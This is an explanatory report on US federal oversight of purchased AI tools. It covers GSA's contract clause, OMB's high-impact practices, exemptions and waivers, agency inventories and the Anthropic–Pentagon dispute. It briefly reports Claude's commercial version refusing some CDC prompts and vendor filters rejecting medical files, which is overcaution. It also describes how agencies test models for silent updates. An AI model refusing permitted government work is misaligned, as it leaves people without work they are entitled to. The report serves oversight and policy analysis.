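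GSA twice revised how its contract clause treats the unbiased AI principles. The March draft required only commercial efforts to follow them, but gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft removed the example and made the duty absolute. The final clause omits most references to the principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. However, *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request.

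The new wording on suspension helps an agency whose evidence is incomplete. Suppose a rerun of the fixed files suggests, but doesn't prove, that an update has made the tool worse. Under either draft, the contractor could have replied that the agency hadn't shown a performance issue, but the final clause allows the agency to suspend the tool while it tests more files.

The clause also overrides the vendor's conflicting terms, including those that users accept by clicking a button (Wiley Rein, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The government keeps its right to assess the model even if the vendor's standard terms forbid performance testing.

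The rule on subcontractors probably leaves out some model developers. Wiley Rein describes a subcontractor under the clause as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. If the integrator sends claim files to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause covers it. If the integrator instead downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees a claim file. The clause then probably doesn't cover the developer, although only the developer knows how it trained the model. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, the chipmaker, had asked for roughly this rule, as Will reports: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The rule is a sensible way to protect medical records, but it is a poor way to learn how a developer trained its model.

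Fully open models largely avoid the problem. GSA uses that term only for models whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. An agency that chose one could inspect the training data without anyone's permission.

Decommissioning costs are the costs of removing a tool after the government terminates a contract for cause. Suppose the agency places an $8 million order for the disability tool, terminates the order for cause, and spends $3 million on moving its records and retraining examiners. The contractor would owe at most $2 million, and the agency would pay at least $1 million. An agency that expects high decommissioning costs should negotiate a better remedy or keep its examiners able to work without the tool.

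### Terms that help with testing and terms with other aims

For a high-impact use, the right to test the product matters most, followed by the contractor's seven-day notice of harmful changes and the chance to run old and new models side by side. The right to suspend lets the agency act on a bad result. Both drafts also required contractors to provide existing documents on request, including those the agency needs for its M-25-21 impact assessment.

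The March draft also required any system that reasoned in steps or searched for records to show a summary of the steps, the sources it retrieved, and which model it sent each query to and why. An agency could use those records to find out that a cheaper model had done part of the work, or that the search function had never fetched a page. The June draft still called for some disclosure of intermediate steps, which contractors resisted. An agency buying the disability tool should require the records it needs in its own order, because they would help it explain individual errors, which a count of wrong denials can't do.

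Other provisions serve different purposes. GSA's March ban on foreign AI concerned security and industrial policy. Its rules on data ownership protect the government's information, and the power to look for ideological content carries out the executive order. The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's policies. That might have stopped a filter from rejecting medical files that mention suicide, but it would also have overridden limits that a vendor had set for good reasons. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, welcomed a narrower license in June (PSC 2026).

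None of these terms sets an acceptable error rate for disability claims, so the agency has to write one. Suppose the vendor promises to wrongly deny no more than 7% of valid claims, and the agency tests the tool on 1,000 valid claims. If the contract treats any result above 7% as a breach, a tool that exactly keeps the promise will fail about half the time by chance. A fairer threshold adds a margin:

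0.07 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.083.

A tool with a true rate of 7% would exceed 8.3% in about 5% of tests, while one with a true rate of 10% would exceed it in about 96%. The contract could then reduce the vendor's fee after one failed test and let the agency terminate it after two.

### Duties that contractors say they can't meet

Contractors' main complaint is that GSA would hold them responsible for models they don't control. In its August comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that major providers won't negotiate their standard terms and don't sign attestations for individual customers. A contractor that builds on their models therefore has no leverage to pass GSA's duties on to them. BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and custom systems. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes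 and Delmare, 2026) noted that the June duties could apply to companies that had never signed the government's contract.

GSA relaxed some of the clause's requirements. Under the June draft, contractors had 72 hours to report any known failure to follow the clause, however small. Wiley Rein explains that they must now report only material violations. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors, and can show compliance through subcontracts, signed attestations and records of their checks. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was trying to reduce duplicate work and "improve commercial workability".

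This settles much of the argument about who is to blame, but the agency learns little from it. If the developer refuses to answer the integrator's questions about training data, the integrator may have done everything the contract requires, and the agency still has nothing to write about the data in its impact assessment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also points out that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, and a developer could easily claim that its choice of training data is a trade secret.

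In its comments, the Coalition accepted that contractors can document their own instructions to the model, their checks on the search function, and samples of the output. For the disability tool, those records would help explain many errors. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with frontier developers and publish a list of those that accept. The questions would then go to the companies that know the answers, and a small integrator wouldn't have to bargain with a company many times its size.

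The Coalition's objection to absolute truthfulness was also sound. The June draft required contractors to ensure that the model was "truthful", but no language model is right every time. Every contractor would have been in breach from the first day, and the government could have chosen whom to punish. "Reasonable efforts" is fairer but just as hard to measure, so a limit on wrong denials would give both sides a clearer standard.

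Undisclosed tests are a harder problem because a contractor can fairly object that it can't fix faults it isn't allowed to see, or challenge a test with wrong answers in it. But if the agency hands over the whole test, the developer can train on it. According to PilieroMazza, the June draft compromises by having the government share enough information for the contractor to correct an alleged performance problem. The disability agency could release 20 of the files that the tool got wrong, after removing personal details, and replace them in its private test set. If the contractor disputes the test's answers for those files, an examiner outside the project could review them.

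The last objection is that strict terms will drive bidders away. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all criticized the June draft, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final clause but still thought parts of it could discourage technology companies. In response to the Coalition's complaint that bidders couldn't judge their risk while the cap on decommissioning costs was blank, GSA set the cap at 25%.

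The clause has been mandatory only since 19 October, so it is too early to know whether bidders will stay away. Losing bidders could also weaken oversight, because if only one company bids for the disability contract, the agency will have trouble getting any access that the company doesn't want to give. But a vendor that stays away because it won't let the government measure its error rate is probably a poor choice for deciding disability claims.

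### Data protection and political pressure

Civil liberties groups had different concerns. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn wrote in a letter that the unbiased AI principles were a key concern. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT later called the final clause a significant improvement and a stronger basis for protecting government data. That protection matters to claimants because their medical records pass through the tool.

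The groups worry that officials could use the clause to push a political agenda. Anex-Ries told Will that "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" can be interpreted broadly, and that an official might still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing models for bias but objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because nobody knows what it covers.

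The risk grows when a contract combines that phrase with the right to suspend a model at any time. An official who dislikes a model's answers about vaccines or race could test it for ideological content, keep the test private, and suspend the model without having to prove a fault. Tillipman told Will that GSA had limited discretion because the executive order requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles, but welcomed the cuts with "Hallelujah". Anex-Ries thought the shorter text left less opportunity for political use.

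Removing the agency's right to test would protect vendors from having test results used as a political pretext, but it would also take away the agency's best means of finding wrong denials. A better safeguard is for the agency to record its measures and thresholds before each test and keep the results where an auditor can read them. An official could still suspend the disability tool for a political reason, but would find it harder to present that decision as a finding about accuracy.

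Tillipman argues that contracts between an agency and a company lack the public deliberation, accountability and permanence of a law, and that enforcing them depends on what the government can observe. Under the June draft, the contractor decided inside its own systems whether a usage record counted as government data, and didn't have to record the decision. The government could request existing documents, but it wouldn't know to ask about events it was unaware of.

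GSA responded to part of this by defining "government usage context", the central phrase in Tillipman's article, in terms close to the test the article proposed. The definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, a log showing a surge in claims for one lung disease could qualify even if it contains no names. But a clearer definition doesn't let an agency see whether the vendor applied it correctly. The agency can catch an unreported model change by rerunning its files through the model, but it has no similar way to check what the vendor does with the logs.

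### How much bargaining power the government has

All these terms work only if vendors have something to lose. An integrator with an $8 million order does, but the developer of the underlying model may not, especially if it has sold its own product to the government for almost nothing.

Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates directly with software companies for the whole government. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge $1 for access to their chat products, and that Google would charge 47 cents per agency. In September, xAI agreed to charge 42 cents per agency for 18 months. Some of those offers were for only a year, but GSA is still making discount agreements. According to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026), GSA signed one in October 2026 with (US)AI, a small Maryland company, for discounted licenses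 and pilots until September 2028.

At prices as low as $1, most of the financial remedies are very small. An agency that withholds payment withholds only $1. If GSA's cap applied to a $1 order, the vendor would owe at most 25 cents toward removing the product, however much the agency spent. Under the False Claims Act, three times the price would be $3, and only the penalty for each claim would be noticeable.

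A vendor that charges $1 presumably wants something else, such as future sales or millions of employees who are used to its product. The agency can withhold these by choosing a competitor, but it loses that leverage as staff come to depend on the product. When the offer ends, the vendor can then raise the price or refuse new testing terms. An agency should therefore get testing rights and an export of its records in the first agreement, even if the product is nearly free.

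Federal contracts also make up a small share of the largest developers' revenue. In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a one-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By the end of that year, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion, so the agreement's maximum value was about 1% of that revenue. A contract of that size is worth pursuing, but it is probably too small to make the company reveal its training methods or maintain a separate model for one benefits agency.

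The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a harsher test. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon reportedly demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The company didn't agree, and all federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. So the government was willing to carry out its threat, and a frontier developer was willing to lose federal business rather than agree. The case is weaker evidence about oversight, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of the model, not more access for testing. A developer that refuses on principle to lift such limits might still provide testing access for a fee.

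The GSA clause shows that vendors can also influence the government, which did not dictate the terms. After receiving more than 75 comments on the June draft, GSA narrowed the clause's scope, softened the duty of truthfulness and fixed the cap on costs. Many of those changes were improvements.

The GSA clause may have more influence as a model for other buyers. Tillipman expects other agencies to copy it, since it will apply to contracts worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Zava recommends that private companies adopt its combination of advance notice, access to the new model and buyer-run tests, but warns that they lack GSA's bargaining power. If banks and hospitals want the same month of side-by-side testing, a developer can build it once and sell it to all of them. It can't do this with requests that only the government makes, such as a search for ideological content.

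An individual agency can also make vendors compete on access. In M-26-04, OMB notes that agencies may use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation lists them as a factor. The disability agency's solicitation could offer points for a log of model versions, a fixed version of the model and 11,000 free test queries. Two integrators bidding for the same $8 million order would probably care about those points even if a frontier developer did not, and at least one may choose a model whose developer will cooperate.

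## Exemptions, waivers and stopping a noncompliant system

GSA's clause allows an agency to suspend a model at any time, and OMB's M-25-21 requires an agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. They must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't properly reduce its risks.

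Some of these duties are easier to check than others. The agency must stop using the disability tool if it has no impact assessment, however accurate the tool is. But if the assessment is complete and the tool wrongly denies 15% of valid claims, officials have to judge whether that is bad enough to stop using it, because OMB sets no maximum error rate.

### Stopping a use, suspending a model and terminating a contract

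An agency stops a use when it no longer lets the AI do a particular job. The duty OMB imposes covers the AI functionality, not the whole product, so the agency could switch off the disability tool's recommendations and keep the function that finds pages in a file, as long as the search alone isn't high-impact. The stop can also be temporary. If staff discover that nobody completed an impact assessment, examiners can decide claims without the tool until staff complete one, and the vendor's contract can continue meanwhile.

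Suspending a model stops every use that relies on it, such as searching for fraud or drafting emails, even if those uses comply. The integrator may offer to replace the model in the disability tool, but that would probably be a significant modification, so the agency would have to test and assess the tool again.

M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to terminate the contract for a noncompliant system. An agency that does may lose the logs it needs to find and reopen bad decisions. Ending the purchase also doesn't guarantee that employees stop using AI for the same work. An examiner who loses the disability tool might paste medical files into a chatbot that the agency buys under another contract.

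### Three ways to continue without full compliance

An agency can keep using AI for a purpose on OMB's presumed high-impact list without following every practice if it makes a determination, runs a pilot or grants a waiver.

| | Determination | Pilot | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The use isn't high-impact, so no practice applies | The practices apply only where practicable | One or more practices don't apply |
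| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The Chief AI Officer, who certifies the pilot | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate the decision |
| Main condition | The use doesn't meet OMB's definition | Limited scale and duration, with a choice to opt in or out when possible | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
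| How long it lasts | No set limit, but the Chief AI Officer may revisit it | No set maximum | The Chief AI Officer must recertify it every year |
| What OMB receives | The documents, on request | An entry in the yearly inventory | A report within 30 days of granting or revoking it |
| What the public sees | A summary with reasons | An entry in the inventory | A summary with reasons |

The waiver has the strictest conditions. The Chief AI Officer must base it on a written assessment of the risks of that system in that setting, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. A waiver could make sense for a system that shuts off a gas leak, if waiting for a human to approve each shutdown would be more dangerous. For the disability tool, the agency would probably have to argue that stopping the tool would impede critical operations. Some agencies have set a stricter rule. According to National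 Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

A determination removes all seven practices, yet needs less senior approval than a waiver of one. OMB's disclosure instructions are also weaker for determinations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to publish their waivers and justifications by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps a use secret must still publish how many practices it has waived for that use. The guidance has no comparable instructions for determinations, although M-25-21 requires a public summary of each one. M-25-21 is also inconsistent about whether agencies must routinely report determinations to OMB. Its main text has agencies provide them on request, while its closing table of deadlines calls for annual reports.

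The pilot exemption depends on the word "limited", which OMB doesn't define. An agency that decides a million claims a year could run a year-long pilot on 5% of them, covering 50,000 people, and call it limited. If 40% of those people had valid claims and the tool wrongly denied 7% of the valid claims, 1,400 people would lose benefits they were entitled to, unless examiners caught the errors. The public would also learn less about a pilot than about a deployed tool, because OMB requires agencies to answer the inventory's questions on testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

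### The personnel office's reading of "principal basis"

Most determinations depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. The most detailed official guidance on that phrase comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), issued by OPM's director on 27 August, advises agencies how to apply the phrase to hiring. OPM consulted OMB, but the guidance is not an official OMB determination, and M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict.

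Kupor starts from OMB's rule that human oversight doesn't by itself exempt a use, and argues that the test is which evidence or reasoning actually justifies the decision. The AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. If the official merely approves the output, it is a principal basis even though a human signed the decision.

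Kupor applies this test to several common tools:

- A summary of an applicant's documents is typically not a principal basis if the official reviews the whole package and would reach the same result from the original documents.
- A recommendation to reject an applicant becomes a principal basis if the official's recorded reasons only restate the AI's.
- A score or ranking is typically not a principal basis if an official can trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can review how the AI produced it, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.
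- A warning about missing paperwork is typically not a principal basis if staff check the original documents before they act on any warning that could remove a candidate.

OPM issued the guidance because it thought agencies were too cautious. Some had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*.

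Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries argued that a tool that assesses, summarizes and makes recommendations about a candidate is likely to strongly affect who gets the job, and that agencies could still exempt it from the safeguards. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is much easier to answer, but a rule based on it would cover many minor uses, such as a tool that sorts applications by date.

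Kupor's conditions are stricter than OPM's caution suggests, and they may remove much of the summary tool's benefit. If an official must review the entire package for each of 300 applicants, at 15 minutes each, the work takes 75 hours with or without a summary. The official saves time mainly by reading less, and then the summary starts to become a basis for the decision. An agency also can't know that officials would reach the same result from the original documents unless it tests this on a sample, so it has to do a good deal of testing before it can show that the tool is exempt from testing.

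### A ranking, a summary and a fraud flag

Suppose a tool ranks 200 applicants for a job, and a personnel specialist sends ten of them to the hiring manager. The specialist may change the order but follows it 97% of the time. The agency can't tell from that figure whether the ranking is a principal basis for the specialist's choices, because the specialist might have chosen the same people without it. The agency could ask other specialists to choose ten from the same pool without seeing the ranking. If their lists share an average of only six names with the tool's top ten, staff who see the ranking are probably deferring to it.

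If nobody read the other 190 applications, the ranking was the only basis for leaving those applicants out. A certified scoring plan doesn't change this, because an official who could have traced a score but never looked at it hasn't made an independent judgment.

The second case concerns an administrative law judge, an agency employee who hears appeals from people denied benefits. (M-25-21 doesn't cover the federal courts.) A model summarizes an 800-page file and cites a page for every fact. The judge checks each cited page and refers only to those pages in the decision, so the record appears to justify the result. But if the summary omits a psychiatric report on page 640, the judge may never see it. Under Kupor's test, the summary is a principal basis for the decision unless the judge reviews the whole file. An agency that expects judges to check only the citations should therefore treat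 the tool as high-impact.

In the third case, a model flags benefit payments that may be fraudulent, and an investigator examines each flagged payment. Any decision to end the benefits is based on the investigator's evidence, so the flag isn't a principal basis for that decision. But the flag is the basis for opening the investigation, and the use is high-impact if the investigation itself has a significant effect. It clearly does if the agency freezes payments during it. Kupor treats even a delayed job offer as affecting access to employment, and by the same reasoning a delayed benefit payment should count. If a clerk only checks an address in the agency's own records, the effect is probably too small.

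In the fraud case, asking only what justifies each decision can also miss the model's effect. Suppose the model flags 1% of one group and 2% of another, with 100,000 people in each, and investigators find violations in 10% of the cases they open in each group. Then 100 people in the first group lose benefits and 200 in the second. The investigators may have had good evidence in all 300 cases, but the model caused the difference by choosing whom they investigated. An agency that exempted the model because humans made the final decisions wouldn't have to look for such a difference.

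The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has relied on a similar distinction. Its ELITE tool, from the software company Palantir, helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS determined that ELITE isn't high-impact because it produces only standardized address data. Although an address doesn't justify an arrest, it may well determine which homes officers visit.

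### How many uses are high-impact

In their first count for 2024, agencies reported 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of these, or 91%, received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work to reduce new risks. M-25-21 doesn't provide for extensions, so an agency that missed the 2026 deadline was supposed to stop using the system unless one of the three exceptions applied.

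The final 2024 inventory had roughly 2,133 uses, more than the first count, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in 2024 and 445 high-impact uses in 2025. Their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA began to include research projects and went from 18 reported uses to 425. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

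Agencies placed another 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". They exempted about one use for every four they accepted as high-impact. DHS alone listed 46 exempted uses in January 2026, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the two years. Of those in the riskier category in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, the disputed phrase. Eight other uses gained the label. Most agencies seem to have carried over their earlier judgments.

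More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a practice, and many agencies submitted their entries before the April deadline. But some agencies reported unfinished work. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* found that the FBI hadn't completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

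### What agencies reported at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop's reporters asked 28 agencies about the April deadline and checked their updated inventories.

| Agency | What it did | What remained unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Nothing, according to the department |
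| NASA | Said it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements | Monitoring and independent review for its one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retired | Nothing, according to the department |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
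| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact | Not stated |

The Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation had published no update and didn't respond. FedScoop found that few agencies had a waiver in use. One was the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also listed the tool as not high-impact, and tools that aren't high-impact don't need a waiver.

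Waivers are probably rare because agencies had easier choices, though agencies may also have seldom needed them. An agency can relabel a use or call it a pilot without showing that compliance would cause harm or renewing a determination every year.

DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing fields but had also changed the status of several tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". Customs and Border Protection decided that an app for checking travelers' identities was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had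 previously reported.

ICE's change may have been genuine if the agency also cut the number of officers using the license plate tool and set an end date. The inventory doesn't show that it did either. If ICE changed only the label, the tool wouldn't meet the conditions for a pilot, and the agency should have stopped using it in April.

### Uses that ended

No agency appears to have publicly named a high-impact tool and said it stopped using it because the tool failed the minimum practices. Labor's statement comes closest, but the department didn't identify any tool or say whether it had stopped one. NASA and Veterans Affairs didn't name their tools either. GSA said it hadn't had to terminate any use for noncompliance.

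ICE may have retired two tools by July because they were noncompliant. One was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes. ICE began using it in January 2026, while pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the independent review were still in progress. The agency gave no reason for retiring either tool, and poor results, bad publicity or an expired contract could also explain the decisions.

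The inventories don't show whether agencies have stopped using tools because they were noncompliant. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or roughly 325, were listed as "retired", which OMB defines as included in the previous year's inventory but since discontinued. OMB doesn't ask why a use was retired, and agencies can leave it out after one year. The 325 could include dozens of noncompliant tools or none. The duty to stop may also have prevented some uses that left no record, if officials dropped tools they knew they couldn't test. Adding a field for the reason a use was retired would make the inventories much more informative.

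### Why agencies find it hard to stop

Suppose the disability tool has cut the time per claim from 60 minutes to 35, including checks, and the agency has just enough examiners to decide a million claims a year at that speed. If it switches the tool off, the same examiners can decide only about 583,000. The backlog then grows by about 8,000 claims a week, and some of the people waiting will have no other income. An official could sincerely conclude that stopping the tool would harm claimants more than using it with an unfinished assessment.

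That argument is strongest when the missing practice is minor and staff can complete it quickly. It is weak if nobody has measured the tool's errors, because the official then can't compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. The official also has a personal reason to continue. The backlog from stopping would show up in next week's figures, while wrong denials emerge slowly through appeals, and some claimants never appeal.

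Vendor involvement can make a noncompliant system harder to stop. Brookings found that contractors took part in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. If a vendor built the interface examiners use and stores the records, the agency may not be able to turn off the recommendations without losing the interface and records too. A replacement takes time to buy and then needs its own tests and impact assessment.

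An agency can prepare for this before it deploys the tool. It can require a switch that turns off only the recommendations, and it can keep examiners in practice by having them decide a tenth of claims without the tool.

Nobody outside an agency can easily force it to stop using a noncompliant system. Claimants have no rights under M-25-21, and the memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline. OMB can ask for documents and review what agencies report, but DHS went three months past the deadline without any public sign that OMB had ordered it to stop using a tool. In 2024, Amos Toh told Federal News Network that agencies' own AI officers had too much discretion over both waivers and the meaning of "principal basis". Under M-25-21, a less senior official can now decide what "principal basis" means.

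Auditors can expose noncompliance, as they did at the IRS, but they can't switch off a tool. They also depend on agencies for evidence. *DOGE Data Protection* (GAO, 2026) reports that agencies withheld records GAO had requested for an audit of data safeguards.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

The largest attempt so far to end federal use of a vendor's AI grew out of the dispute over usage terms between Anthropic and the Pentagon (now called the Department of War by the administration), and had nothing to do with the minimum practices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts.

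Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said its training and testing showed Claude wasn't safe for these purposes. The bans existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

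On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise national security systems.

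The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions. It first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. In court it backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It then argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic because the company had criticized the Pentagon's views in the press.

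The case record includes one complaint about how Claude behaved. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

The courts have since split. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the President's and Hegseth's orders, and on 3 April GSA said it was restoring Anthropic's technology, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but said the Pentagon could still choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government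 was expected to appeal.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second statute, and the company challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. Anthropic said it was considering further review. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

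The government therefore tried to end the use of a model across all agencies without evidence that the model performed badly. It acted within three days of its ultimatum, while several agencies took months to report whether their high-impact tools met OMB's practices. This is partly because the President, unlike a reviewer inside one agency, can give an order to every agency at once. But it also suggests that agencies can stop using a tool quickly when their leaders insist.

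The dispute gives a benefits agency reason to plan for suddenly losing its model. If the disability tool had run on Claude, the President's order would have applied to it regardless of its test results. The agency would have received about 96,000 claims between the order and GSA's announcement on 3 April. It could have had examiners decide them without the tool, or asked the integrator to switch to another model. A hurried switch would have meant relying on an untested model for recommendations, unless the agency had already run the replacement on its test files.
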